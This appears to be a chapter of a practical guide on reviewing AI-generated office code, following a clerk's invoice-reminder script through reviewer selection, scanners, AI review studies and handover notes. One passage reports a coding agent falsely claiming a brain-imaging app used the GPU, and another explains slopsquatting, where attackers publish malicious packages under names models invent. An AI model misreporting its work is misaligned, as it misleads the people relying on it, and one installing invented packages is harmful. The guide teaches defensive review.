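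The warning is about many organisations, not all, and it doesn't help much with deciding about a particular script. Separate NCSC advice is more useful for that. According to *VK adviseert tegen gebruik van vibe coding voor gevoelige data en secrets*, on the Dutch site Security.NL, the agency considers vibe coding fine for demonstrations and for trying out ideas, but not for login code on a public website, code that processes sensitive customer data, or anything that handles passwords or similar secrets. It adds that what feels risky now may be routine in a year, but that organisations should act on what the tools can do today.

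By that standard, the clerk should not rely on vibe coding alone for the invoice script, which contains a password and a list of who owes money. The version that only produces a list would still use customer data but would not need a password.

### The case against reviewing everything

Some security advisers would skip this sorting. ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them* quotes one who says that no code should go into use until someone who understands it has approved it. The rule is simple and doesn't depend on a non-programmer's judgement of the risk. It is probably right for code that a company sells or puts on the internet.

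Having a qualified reviewer check every script in an office would waste a lot of money. An error in the clerk's monthly totals might cost £20 of somebody's time, so a £160 review could never pay for itself.

It would also cause delays. If the clerk waits two weeks for a reviewer, customers may go two weeks without reminders, and some will pay later as a result. Reviewers also have limited time, so checking harmless scripts leaves them less time for the customer website. Software teams already have this problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations*, reports that AI is writing software faster than people can review it, and that a third of security chiefs still rely on manual checks before launch.

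A strict rule may also lead people to hide their scripts. Someone who expects a long wait or a refusal can run the script without telling anyone. Nobody then reviews the script, and the firm doesn't know it exists. If the clerk leaves, nobody else will know where the password is or why customers are getting emails. It is hard to say how common this is, because people who hide scripts don't report them. The NCSC has warned about a related problem, the security risks of AI tools that staff use without approval (SC Media UK, *UK's NCSC warns of security risks from unapproved AI tools*).

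A lighter rule would let people run low-risk scripts after their own checks, provided they tell someone what the script does and where it is. But the requester chooses the risk level, and may choose wrongly. A five-minute conversation with someone who programs would catch many of those mistakes in a small fraction of the time a review takes. The clerk could describe the script in two sentences, and the programmer should be able to tell from the mention of a mailbox password that it needs a proper review.

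## Finding a qualified reviewer inside the organisation

The clerk has to work out who in the firm might be qualified to review the invoice script. Many organisations could borrow a rule from the UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard for the department's own engineers last updated on 20 March 2026. It requires "suitably qualified and experienced people" to review and approve AI-assisted code before it reaches production, meaning real use. The standard treats AI systems as tools, not team members, so an AI reviewer's approval would not be enough.

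The standard doesn't define "qualified". A team of engineers can probably manage without a definition, because its members all program and know each other's work, but the clerk may not know anyone who programs. A general list of credentials wouldn't help much, since the knowledge a reviewer needs depends on what could be wrong with the code in question.

### Which knowledge finds which fault

| Kind of fault | Example in the invoice script | Knowledge needed | Who might have it |
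|---|---|---|---|
| The code handles data wrongly | Invoices disappear if the script can't read their due dates | Python and pandas | A developer, or an analyst who uses pandas |
| The code breaks a business rule | It chases an invoice that a credit note has cancelled | Credit control | The clerk or the credit manager |
| The code exposes access | The mailbox password is in the file | Security | The IT team |
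| The code sends data to the wrong people | It finds addresses by customer name, but two accounts share the name Delta Print | Data protection, and who these customers are | The data protection lead, with the clerk |
| The code doesn't suit a system it connects to | It reads dates month first, but the accounts system writes them day first | The accounts system and the mail server | The people who run those systems |

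One person may cover several rows, but this script needs at least a programmer and someone who understands credit notes, which reduce or cancel what a customer owes on an invoice. The clerk knows that Marsh & Sons owes nothing on invoice 7731, but can't see why the script still sends a reminder for it. A programmer can see that one line keeps only the rows marked "Invoice" and discards the credit notes, but might well think this sensible, since nobody sends reminders about credit notes.

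A programmer who knows about credit notes can still get the script wrong. An obvious repair is to subtract each account's credit notes from its overdue invoices. For Marsh & Sons that gives £480 − £480 = £0, so no reminder goes out, which is right. But suppose another customer has an overdue invoice for £300 and a second invoice for £500 that isn't due until next month. The customer also has a £300 credit note for damaged goods on the second invoice. The repaired script calculates £300 − £300 = £0 and sends nothing, although the customer's £300 is overdue. The Python works as the programmer intended. The clerk would recognise the mistake from this example but couldn't repair the code.

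The repair also needs information that both of them may lack. The exported file has no column showing which invoice a credit note belongs to, and the person who runs the accounts system probably knows whether the export can include one.

### An expert in the wrong field

People who write good code can still lack the knowledge they need in someone else's speciality. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack ran workshops on reproducible code for several years and is a co-author of *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, published in December 2025, he describes asking the coding agent Claude Code for a Python version of a brain-imaging tool, which he wanted to run faster by using his Mac's graphics processor (GPU).

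Poldrack writes that he is "not a GPU expert," so he let the agent proceed and soon had an app that ran. Quick tests showed that the app was much slower than the original and wasn't using the GPU, although the agent had reported that it was. After several hours of debugging, the agent concluded that the algorithm he had given it wouldn't work on that GPU.

Poldrack would presumably make a good reviewer of ordinary Python for brain imaging, but on GPU code he was in much the same position as the clerk. He caught the problem by timing the program, a self-check anyone can do. Researchers can also understand their discipline well without knowing exactly what their generated code does, as Edmunds warns in *Responsible use of AI in research software*.

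For the clerk, "knows Python" is therefore too loose a description. An analyst who uses pandas every day may never have written anything that logs in to a mail server.

### Where to look

The people who run the systems the code touches are a good place to start. For this script, those are the administrators of the accounts system and the company's email. They may not read Python, but they know what their systems allow, and they will have to deal with any problems the script causes. They may also remember who last connected something similar.

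The next people to try are those who have worked on similar code. Software teams can find them with tools that record who changed each file. *Does reviewer recommendation help developers?*, by Kovalenko, Tintarev and colleagues, reports a survey of Microsoft developers that received 508 responses. Between 82% and 91% said they at least sometimes considered a potential reviewer's involvement with the code, depending on how the question described that involvement. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, by Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that reviewers with more experience of a module, or section of a program, are significantly less likely to miss defects in it.

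A new office script has no edit history, so the clerk should look for the most similar existing script. If the warehouse has a script that emails delivery notices, whoever maintains it has already dealt with the mail server. But the name on an old file may be out of date. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers et al., 2023) describes a tool at Meta that chose reviewers largely by who had last changed the code, and sometimes suggested people who had moved on to other projects.

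If the clerk finds no one by either route, they can ask the IT or data team, preferably with a precise question. "Does anyone here use pandas?" will get a more useful answer than "Is anyone here technical?", because many IT staff look after laptops and user accounts and never program.

Larger organisations may keep a skills register, a searchable list of who knows what. Such lists may work better if colleagues help to write them. For the dissertation *Contextual Authority Tagging*, people in ten organisations used keywords to label their own and each other's areas of expertise over five rounds. Both outsiders and the people described judged the results to be high quality. This suggests that colleagues often know each other's expertise, though it doesn't show that the people they name would review code well.

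Some organisations also have communities of practice, groups of people from different departments who share a skill, such as Python users with their own chat channel. The channel is useful for finding a possible reviewer, but a request posted to the whole group may go unanswered because everyone assumes that someone else will reply. Rigby and colleagues studied this problem at Meta, where engineers often asked a whole team for a review. When the software also assigned one likely reviewer, code changes spent 11.6% less time in review.

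The search will probably take several steps. McDonald and Ackerman studied a medium-sized software firm for five months for *Just Talk to Me* (1998), and found that people gradually narrowed down the possible experts, trying to keep the list short but still likely to get them the help they needed. Developers in the Microsoft survey usually knew whom to ask before they started. They had most trouble with code outside their usual area, and some also mentioned being new to a team or not knowing who owned the code. The clerk has all of these problems. The search is easier in a small firm, where there may be only two or three people to consider.

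### The same few names

Most of these methods lead to people already known for helping, who tend to be busy. *Collaborative Overload* (Cross, Rebele and Grant, 2016) reports from research in more than 300 organisations that 3% to 5% of employees typically account for 20% to 35% of the collaboration that adds value. In a sample of 20 organisations, the business leaders colleagues most wanted to consult were also the least engaged in their work and least satisfied with their careers.

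Code review is similarly lopsided. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) examined five large open-source projects and found that 20% of the reviewers did about 80% of the reviews. They then simulated having software choose a replacement for one reviewer of each change. In the Rust programming language project, the busiest 1.5% of reviewers had done 25% of the work. A tool that suggested people who had reviewed the same files before would have raised their share to 59%.

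Choosing whoever is free also has problems. In the simulation, a tool that took workload into account shared reviews more evenly, but it often picked people with little commitment to the project. The number of files that no more than one active developer knew rose by 46%. Hajari and colleagues got better results by combining two rules. If several people already knew the files, the tool chose an expert with few open reviews. Otherwise, it chose someone who was likely to stay and would learn from the review. Reviewers' familiarity with the files rose by 3%, the concentration of work fell by 12%, and the number of poorly known files fell by 28%. Simulated reviews can't show whether the substitutes would have found more faults.

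People don't always accept a reviewer just because that person has time. When Meta's tool began to favour people with lighter workloads, engineers often passed over the first suggestion if that person lacked the right experience. In the Microsoft survey, only 32% of respondents considered a reviewer's workload at least sometimes.

An organisation can reserve its experts for the work that most needs them. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a 2026 system at Meta that adds an expert reviewer only to the riskiest 5% of changes, as scored by an AI model. In a trial with 15,794 of these changes, the extra reviewer and a warning to the author led to about 6% more comments, while the time from submission to completion rose by less than 0.5%. The trial didn't count faults that reached users.

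The clerk can apply the same idea by asking the obvious expert to suggest another reviewer instead of doing the review. A question like "Who else could check a script that sends emails?" takes a minute to answer, and the expert may be glad to pass the job on.

### Judging a candidate

The clerk generally can't judge whether someone's explanation of Python is correct, but can see one fault without reading the code, because the original script never chased invoice 7690. A candidate given that version and the four lines of data should be able to find the reason fairly quickly and explain it in words the clerk can follow. Someone who can't do this shouldn't review the script. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because tracing a known problem is easier than finding one that nobody has noticed.

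The candidate should also have done similar work. The clerk might ask what else they have written that sends email or reads accounts data, and what went wrong with it. Anyone who has done much of this work will have an answer. Replying quickly does not make up for a lack of experience. Engineers at Meta complained that an earlier tool, designed to predict who would respond, often failed to pick the best reviewer for a risky change. Paraspatki and colleagues' replacement gave more weight to recent, substantial work with the same files and the same author. The reviewers it suggested made 9.9% more comments than the old tool's, though they may not have found more faults.

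The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the prompt. Kamalı and colleagues note that programmers sometimes name themselves as reviewers to avoid a rigorous check. Even an honest person who helped word the prompt is likely to read the code with the same assumptions that shaped the prompt. The clerk can explain credit notes to the programmer, but for the same reason the credit manager is a better person to confirm the 30-day rule.

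The reviewer also needs time, ideally a couple of hours that their own manager has agreed to, and must be free to decline the review or reject the script. At Meta, reviewers can withdraw if they don't feel qualified, and anyone reassigning a risky change can give "does not have context" as the reason. A junior analyst may find it hard to reject the script if the clerk's manager has already promised the directors that reminders will start on Monday.

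The best argument for choosing a senior reviewer is that they have the authority to reject code. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve some AI-assisted changes, and 23% of those who answered an open question in the Microsoft survey mentioned seniority, although a few of them meant choosing a junior colleague who would learn from the review. But senior people don't always know enough to find the faults in code, since a head of IT, for example, may not have programmed for ten years.

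Job titles and reputation among managers are unreliable too. When Cross and colleagues map who helps whom in an organisation, at least half the names on the list of strongest collaborators typically surprise its leaders. A junior developer who wrote the delivery-notice script last month could be the best reviewer in the organisation, as long as a manager will support them when they refuse to approve something.

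### When nobody qualifies

Two reviewers with partial knowledge may be enough. An analyst might understand the Python, while the mail administrator understands the password and the server. The clerk can go through the table of faults and write a name beside each row. The review won't cover any row without a name, and adding a second Python programmer wouldn't change that. Naming one person for each row also makes each reviewer less likely to assume that the other has checked the password.

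The firm could pay a freelance programmer or its IT supplier to review the script. An outsider can provide Python and security knowledge but won't know how the firm treats credit notes, so the clerk or the credit manager still has to take part. The outsider can work with made-up invoices instead of the real customer file. It is sensible to pay for the reviewer's time whatever the verdict, so that the reviewer loses nothing by rejecting the script.

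The firm may not need the script, because many accounting packages can send payment reminders and it may already own one that does. The supplier would then maintain the code, but somebody would still have to enter the 30-day rule correctly and test it on a few invoices with known answers.

The clerk can also fall back on the version that only lists overdue invoices, since a competent colleague is much easier to find than a qualified reviewer.

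If none of this is possible, the clerk shouldn't run the script and should keep chasing invoices by hand. That may take several hours a week if the firm has hundreds of open invoices. Meta lets engineers release a risky change without the expert's approval if they add a plan for switching it off safely. That makes sense for a new website feature but not for emails, which can't be taken back once sent.

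## Using automated tools and a second AI before the human review

Qualified reviewers are short of time, and software can find some faults without them. An automated check is a program that examines code by fixed rules, so it gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. An AI reviewer is a language model asked to find faults in code, and it can report problems that no rule covers. The clerk can use both before asking a person to review the code.

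### What automated checks find

| Check | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Results that differ from a stated right answer | Mistakes in cases that nobody wrote a test for |
| Linter | Misspelt names, unused code, untidy layout | A wrong rule in tidy code |
| Static security analysis | Known insecure patterns | Missing safeguards that depend on who should see what |
| Secret scanner | Passwords and access keys in files | Secrets that look like ordinary text |
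| Dependency check | Packages with known vulnerabilities | Malicious packages that nobody has reported |

Tests are probably the most useful of these for the clerk, who has already worked out some answers by hand. The chatbot can turn the four lines from 1 December into a test that fails unless invoice 7690, and only that one, gets a reminder. The clerk, not the model, should supply the expected answer. The chatbot must first separate the code that chooses invoices from the code that sends email, or every test will send real messages.

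A linter would probably flag only a couple of overlong lines in the invoice script. One of those lines also reads the dates in the wrong order, but linters don't check for that.

Static security analysis examines code without running it. Bandit, one of the two scanners Surikov used on code from Claude models, checks for passwords written into Python code and would flag the clerk's. Its other warnings may be less useful. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared scanners' warnings with separate judgements of whether working AI-generated programs were insecure. In one comparison, the scanners flagged 76% to 90% of the programs, depending on the model that wrote them. Between 48% and 61% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 46% to 58% of all the programs, so a warning was very weak evidence that a program was insecure.

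A secret scanner searches files for text in the format of particular companies' access keys, for long random strings, and for words such as "password" next to a value. It finds the clerk's password because the variable is named PASSWORD. It might have missed the password under a vaguer name, because "Tulip-4471" doesn't look random. If the clerk has already pasted the script into a chatbot or emailed it to someone, the mailbox also needs a new password.

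A dependency check compares a program's packages with public lists of known vulnerabilities. The script's two email tools come with Python, so the check could report only an old version of pandas or of a package pandas depends on.

The tools therefore find one of the five faults on their own. Tests that use the clerk's answers can also reveal the wrong date order, the invoices that vanish and the cancelled invoice. The fifth fault, the lookup by customer name, remains because the tools have no information that two accounts are called Delta Print. A test would reveal it only if its data included both accounts, and people who make up test customers usually give them different names.

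### Packages that a model invents

An invented package usually causes an error message, unless someone has published a package with that name. Anyone can publish on PyPI, the public index most Python users install packages from, and models tend to invent the same plausible names repeatedly. An attacker can ask a model for code, note which packages don't exist, and publish malicious ones under those names. Anyone who later gets code with one of those names and installs the package receives the attacker's program. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

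Suppose the clerk asks for a PDF of each invoice, and the new script stops because a package is missing. The chatbot supplies an installation command and the error goes away. The clerk would think the script was fixed, and a malicious package might still produce the PDFs. Some packages run code during installation, so a malicious one can do harm before the script starts. A coding agent may install the package itself, and the clerk may never see an error.

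A dependency check offers little protection against a new malicious package, because it isn't on any list yet. The clerk can look up an unfamiliar package on PyPI before installing it. A first release last week, or a page with no documentation, is a reason to stop. A long history is reassuring but doesn't prove the package is safe. It is often easier to ask the chatbot for a version that uses only Python's built-in tools and well-known packages such as pandas.

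### How much an AI reviewer finds

An AI reviewer receives the code, some instructions and, ideally, a description of what the code should do. In an ordinary chat, it can read only what the user pastes in. An agent can also open related files, run the code and write its own tests. Either way, the reviewer returns a list of findings, sometimes with an overall verdict, and a second run may produce a different list.

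Many tests of AI reviewers use flaws that researchers planted or that are already public. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used real flaws from the code of their employer, Airbnb. Outsiders reported some for a reward, security firms found others in practice attacks, and Airbnb's engineers reported the rest. Each flaw had a known fix, so it must have been in the code just before the fix and gone just after.

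They built two tests from these flaws. The first used 40 of the flaws. An AI assistant traced the change that had introduced each one, one of the researchers confirmed it, and the reviewing agent then examined that change. In the second test, which used 49 flaws, the agent searched the code as it stood just before the fix, starting from a list of files. A model had first checked that each flaw was detectable in this version and not in the repaired one. The agent never saw the original report. A second agent judged the results, counting a detection if acting on the findings would have largely removed the flaw.

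| Model | Flaws found when reviewing the change | Flaws found when searching the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 49 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 | 35 of 49 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 18 of 49 |

The samples are small, so GPT-5.5's true rate for reviewing changes could be from about 38% to 67%. Chance is unlikely to explain its lead over Opus 4.7 on that task, or Sonnet 4.6's lead over Opus 4.7 in the code search, but the smaller differences are less certain. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own findings.

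The agents reviewing changes were instructed to leave out doubtful findings, and when they missed a problem, they usually reported nothing. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no findings. It tended to do this with small changes, such as a one-line edit. All three models consistently missed flaws in business logic and cases where the code revealed information that only the company would know was confidential.

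The study gives no false-alarm rate. Airbnb knows only about the flaws that somebody has reported, so a finding that matches none of them may still be correct. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in a code search, it reported an average of five other problems, and some of those may have been real.

Newer AI models find more security flaws in code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 past changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as the Firefox browser. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found 74% to 78% of the flaws, with no significant difference between them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, found 56%. Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost about $0.44 per change.

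A detection counted only if the model explained the flaw correctly. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. On average, the models found about half of the logic errors and nearly three-quarters of the memory-handling errors. Python programmers rarely have to manage memory themselves, so the figure for logic errors is probably the better guide to the clerk's script. However, the script is short and self-contained, and Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* that even the models of that time were good at spotting beginners' mistakes in short programs.

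### How often it raises false alarms

The clearest figures for a current model come from Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*. They had Claude models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes. It accepted 67% of the wrong ones at its lowest effort setting, where it does the least work, and 45% at the highest setting tested. A review cost $0.04 to $0.12.

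The 45% may overstate how many real faults got through. For 32 of the wrong changes, the stricter tests may have required something that the original request didn't, so some of those changes may have been right to accept. The first author develops a tool that uses AI review, but these results do little to promote it. Approval from Opus 5.5 is still modest evidence that a change is correct. If one change in six is wrong, 83% are correct before review, compared with about 91% of those that Opus 5.5 accepts at the two higher effort settings.

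False alarms look much more common in everyday use. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool, and developers' replies to them. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. Some of these were factually wrong, while others repeated a known point or didn't suit the project. The study left out the roughly 90% of comments that drew no reply, and its data end in September 2025, so the current rate may be quite different.

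The two studies also counted different things. Shen and colleagues counted rejected changes, and told the model to reject a change only if it missed a requirement or had a fault that matters. CodeRabbit comments on many aspects of the code, including style. A narrow request will probably give the clerk fewer findings to sort through.

### Nine office scripts reviewed by Claude Code

One study closely resembles what the clerk might do. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to each write three Python scripts: one to collect product prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort files into folders. They then asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to review each script for common security vulnerabilities and list no more than five.

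It listed exactly five vulnerabilities for every script, 45 in all, or 17 types after merging duplicates. Nine of those types appeared in code from all three models. Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities and that the choice of model made little difference.

Nobody compared the findings with an expert's or tried to exploit them, so the study can't show how many were false alarms or what Claude Code missed. The review also reached its limit every time, which makes it a poor measure of how many faults the scripts contain. The 17 types include leftover code that never runs, which is more a maintenance problem than a security risk.

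The study shows that a non-programmer using this method would get a list of confidently stated technical problems and no easy way to tell which matter. The request also covered only security, so a similar review of the invoice script could leave out the credit notes.

### Whether a second AI can replace the human

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI can usually replace human reviewers, because AI agents can now do everything that software teams want from a code review, faster and more cheaply than people. He also thinks that requiring people to review AI-generated code gives false assurance, because they can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right.

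There is good evidence that AI reviewers find faults that experienced people miss. People had let through all 265 flawed changes that Yang and colleagues used. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* that their AI reviewer found twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five widely used projects, and they demonstrated an attack for each. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that scientists who assessed AI reviews of research papers were impressed that the AI had opened the code and found bugs.

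Cost also strongly favours an AI review. With the earlier invented values, a 10% chance of a serious fault and a 50% chance of finding it, a 40p review pays for itself if a fault would cost more than £8. Adding an hour of the clerk's time to go through the findings, at £20, raises that threshold to about £400, still far below the £3,200 for a human review. If the AI review then halves the chance that a serious fault remains, the threshold for the human review doubles to £6,400, so some scripts that would have justified a human review no longer do.

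A second AI may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss a quarter of faults independently, about 6% of faults will get past both, but if they tend to miss the same faults, up to a quarter could. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are likely to miss the same faults because they share much of their training.

The evidence for having AI review code before a human does is mixed. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewing their own code recognised the vulnerability in 70 of 89 cases where a mathematical tool had proved there was one. So a fresh review by the same model is worth having, at least for well-known weaknesses. But different models also miss the same flaws. If the errors of the four best models in Yang and colleagues' test had been independent, all four would have missed about one of the 265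 flaws, but they all missed 24. Shared blind spots may not fully explain this, since some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Still, Monperrus's remedy of having several models agree before approval will probably add less safety than multiplying their individual miss rates suggests.

For the clerk, missing knowledge is a bigger problem. A good AI reviewer might well warn that customer names may not be unique and suggest matching by account number. But it can't tell when this firm starts to chase a late payment unless someone has written the rule down and supplied it. Monperrus accepts this limit and leaves people to handle any change that depends on requirements the agent hasn't received.

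The clerk also can't judge many of the findings. For example, Claude Code reported header injection in the email scripts, in which text from a data file adds hidden lines to a message, such as an extra recipient. An AI reviewer might report the same problem in the invoice script, which copies document numbers and addresses into message headers. That finding would be wrong, because the Python tool that builds the messages rejects header text containing a line break. A programmer could check this in a few minutes, but the clerk would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

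Asking another model whether a review comment is correct may not help. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether review comments on Python code were technically correct. Claude Opus 5 caught 11.5% of the incorrect comments and GPT-5.5 caught 9.2%, and both accepted about 95% of all comments. The researchers made most of the incorrect comments by altering correct ones, so the rates could differ for naturally occurring mistakes.

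Even a justified rejection can mislead someone who can't read the code. Chen and colleagues found that CodeRabbit rejected 10 of the 12 changes containing the undisclosed vulnerabilities, but correctly identified and supported the vulnerability in only 4. Someone who fixed only what it reported in the other 6 would have left the vulnerability in place.

Finally, a model can't answer to a customer or take responsibility for switching the script off. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable, but a lot of office software falls into neither category. The clerk's manager could accept responsibility based on an AI review alone, but would then be vouching for a script that nobody at the firm had understood.

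The case for replacing human review with AI review is strongest for routine changes in software teams, which have written requirements, good tests and programmers who can judge the findings. It also holds for low-risk scripts that nobody else would have read, such as the one that adds up last year's invoices. For the weekly sales figures, an AI reviewer may find more Python faults than a colleague would, but the colleague is more likely to recognise an implausible figure. The invoice script that sends messages to customers follows rules that are only partly written down, so an AI review should come before the human one and not replace it.

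### Asking for an AI review and passing on the results

The clerk should start a new conversation, preferably with a different company's model, and choose a higher effort setting if there is one. The password must come out of the script first, and made-up customers should replace the real ones. The request could read:

> This Python script should email one reminder for each unpaid invoice more than 30 days past its due date. Our dates put the day first. Credit notes can cancel invoices, and two customers can have the same name. Look for any case where the script would contact the wrong person, send a wrong reminder, leave out an invoice or expose private data. For each problem, give me example rows for the two files, what the script would do with them and what it should do. List separately anything you had to assume about our business, and any security problem I can't test this way. If you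 find nothing wrong, say so. Don't change the script.

The first three sentences give the model something to compare the code with. The clerk can check many of the findings alone by putting the example rows in a copy of the files and seeing what happens. The request doesn't set a number of findings because a model may produce that many regardless of what it finds.

If the clerk then asks a chatbot to fix the problems, it helps to include the scanners' output. Surikov found that repairs by Claude models removed 57% of scanner findings on average when the models had seen those findings, and 42% when they hadn't. The same scanners were used to measure the result, which probably inflates the first figure. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new kind of finding. The clerk should therefore rerun every check after a repair, and ask for a review of the whole script, not just the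 changed lines.

The human reviewer should receive:

- the name and result of each automated check on the final version, and a note of any check the clerk didn't run
- the test cases, with the answers the clerk worked out by hand
- the request to the AI reviewer and its complete reply, including the assumptions it listed
- a note of which findings the clerk fixed, which turned out to be false alarms, and which the clerk couldn't judge

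The findings the clerk couldn't judge deserve the most attention from the reviewer. The reviewer may still do better to read the script before the AI's reply, so that the reply doesn't determine where they look.

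## Handing the code over and reviewing it

A reviewer who receives only the invoice script has to guess what the clerk wanted before deciding whether the code does it. A one-page note removes most of the guesswork. It should contain:

- the purpose of the code, in one sentence
- the prompts, complete and in order
- what the code reads, and what it changes, sends or deletes
- a small sample of input, with the output the requester expects from it
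- the checks already done, with their results
- what the requester doesn't understand
- a statement that a language model wrote the code

The clerk can write all of this without reading Python. Suppose the chatbot has corrected the order of day and month, but the other four faults remain, and the clerk hasn't tried any scanners or AI reviewers. The analyst who looks after the warehouse's delivery-notice script has agreed to do the review. The clerk sends the script, two test files and this note:

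> This script should email one reminder for each invoice that a customer still owes us more than 30 days after its due date. The credit manager has confirmed the 30-day rule. A chatbot wrote all of the code, and I can't read Python. My prompts and its replies are in prompts.txt. The script reads open_items.csv and customers.csv, and sends email from the credit control mailbox. As far as I know, it doesn't change or delete anything. I've taken the password out of your copy. In mine it's near the top, and I don't know whether that matters. The test files contain our four open items from 1 December, and the customer list with made-up email addresses. I expect one reminder, for invoice 7690, to account 1108, because invoice 7918 isn't due yet and credit note 7802 cancels invoice 7731. But the script gives three reminders, two for 7690 and one for 7731. I don't understand why 7690 goes out twice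 or what the script does with credit notes. The first version also read our dates in the American order, but the chatbot fixed that and my test dates now come out right. I haven't run a security scanner or asked another AI to review the code. I'll run the script every Monday and answer customers' questions, but nobody has agreed to maintain the code yet.

It may be tempting to leave out the failed test, but it gives the analyst somewhere to start.

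### What helps a reviewer

Reviewers who think AI wrote some code spend longer on it, but they don't necessarily read it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and included a prompt in each label. Each passage had the label for only some participants.

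Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, especially when the code was complex. The difference reached 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they didn't read more thoroughly, although many said they did. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

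Of the fourteen participants who used the prompts, five treated them as requirements and checked the code against them, seven read them to understand the code, and two did both. Reviewers may be less interested in long conversations. Developers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether a reviewer needs an author's conversation history with the AI. One thought it would show which sections to look at more closely, while another thought it might be hard to follow and didn't care how the author had prompted code that worked. Putting the conversation in a separate file, as the clerk did, lets reviewers read it or skip it.

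The prompts show what the clerk asked for, but not always why. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, distinguish between a summary of a change and the intent behind it. For example, a summary might say that a request to another system now has a five-second time limit, while the intent is to stop the program from hanging when that system doesn't respond. At Meta, they had a model infer the intent of 121 AI-generated changes from the conversations with the AI and related documents, without showing it the code. About 88% of the intentions the model listed matched ones a researcher had identified, and it found about 88% of the researcher's list.

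A chatbot could therefore probably draft the clerk's statement of purpose, but it could not recover something the clerk had never mentioned. The original request did not mention credit notes, and the words "still owes us" in the note supply that missing information.

Reviewers also want evidence of testing and someone to take responsibility. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience about changes written by AI. A vague or generic AI-written description would make 64.9% of them more likely to postpone or skip a review, and a change in behaviour without tests would do the same for 51.0%. Before starting a review, 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The clerk admits in the note that nobody has agreed to maintain it, and the analyst could reasonably wait until somebody does.

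Many of these reviewers would also expect more understanding than the clerk has. If a newcomer seemed to have submitted AI output without examining it, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before agreeing to review it. The clerk can't explain the Python, but can explain the job it has to do and show a worked example. That may help considerably, since 81.2% said they would give a lot of weight to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me".

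A chatbot's fluent description of a change is a poor substitute for the author's own explanation. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who compared their reviews with reviews from before AI coding tools, 47% said descriptions lacked necessary context less often, and 20% said more often. But 42% said they spent extra time understanding poorly explained changes more often, against 25% who said less often, and 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change. One plausible explanation is that AI writes longer descriptions without supplying the reasons a reviewer needs.

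Developers in the survey also picked the two remedies they considered most helpful for the problems of code review. The most popular was having authors review their own work first, which 27% chose, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. The study didn't measure whether either remedy helps reviewers find more faults.

### Confirming the intent and running a copy

The analyst begins with questions, because a reviewer who misunderstands the code's purpose can't tell whether the code is right. The analyst asks whether invoices and credit notes are the only types of document in the file, and whether a customer who got a reminder last Monday and still hasn't paid should get another this Monday. The clerk answers yes to both. The analyst then asks whether the reminder should give the original amount or the balance when a credit note covers part of an invoice, and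 the clerk chooses the balance.

Before running the script, the analyst skims it for code that deletes or sends anything or connects to another system. *Critical Eye*, part of the Fritsche Lab research group's guide to using AI-generated code, warns against running such code before reviewing what it changes. The only risky part of this script is the block that sends email. The analyst replaces it with a line that prints each message on the screen, then runs the script in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the analyst can cut off from the firm's systems and delete afterwards. The analyst also sets the script's date to 1 December 2026, because the script normally uses today's date and the right answer for the test file would change as the invoices got older.

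The script prints the three messages that the clerk reported, and no errors.

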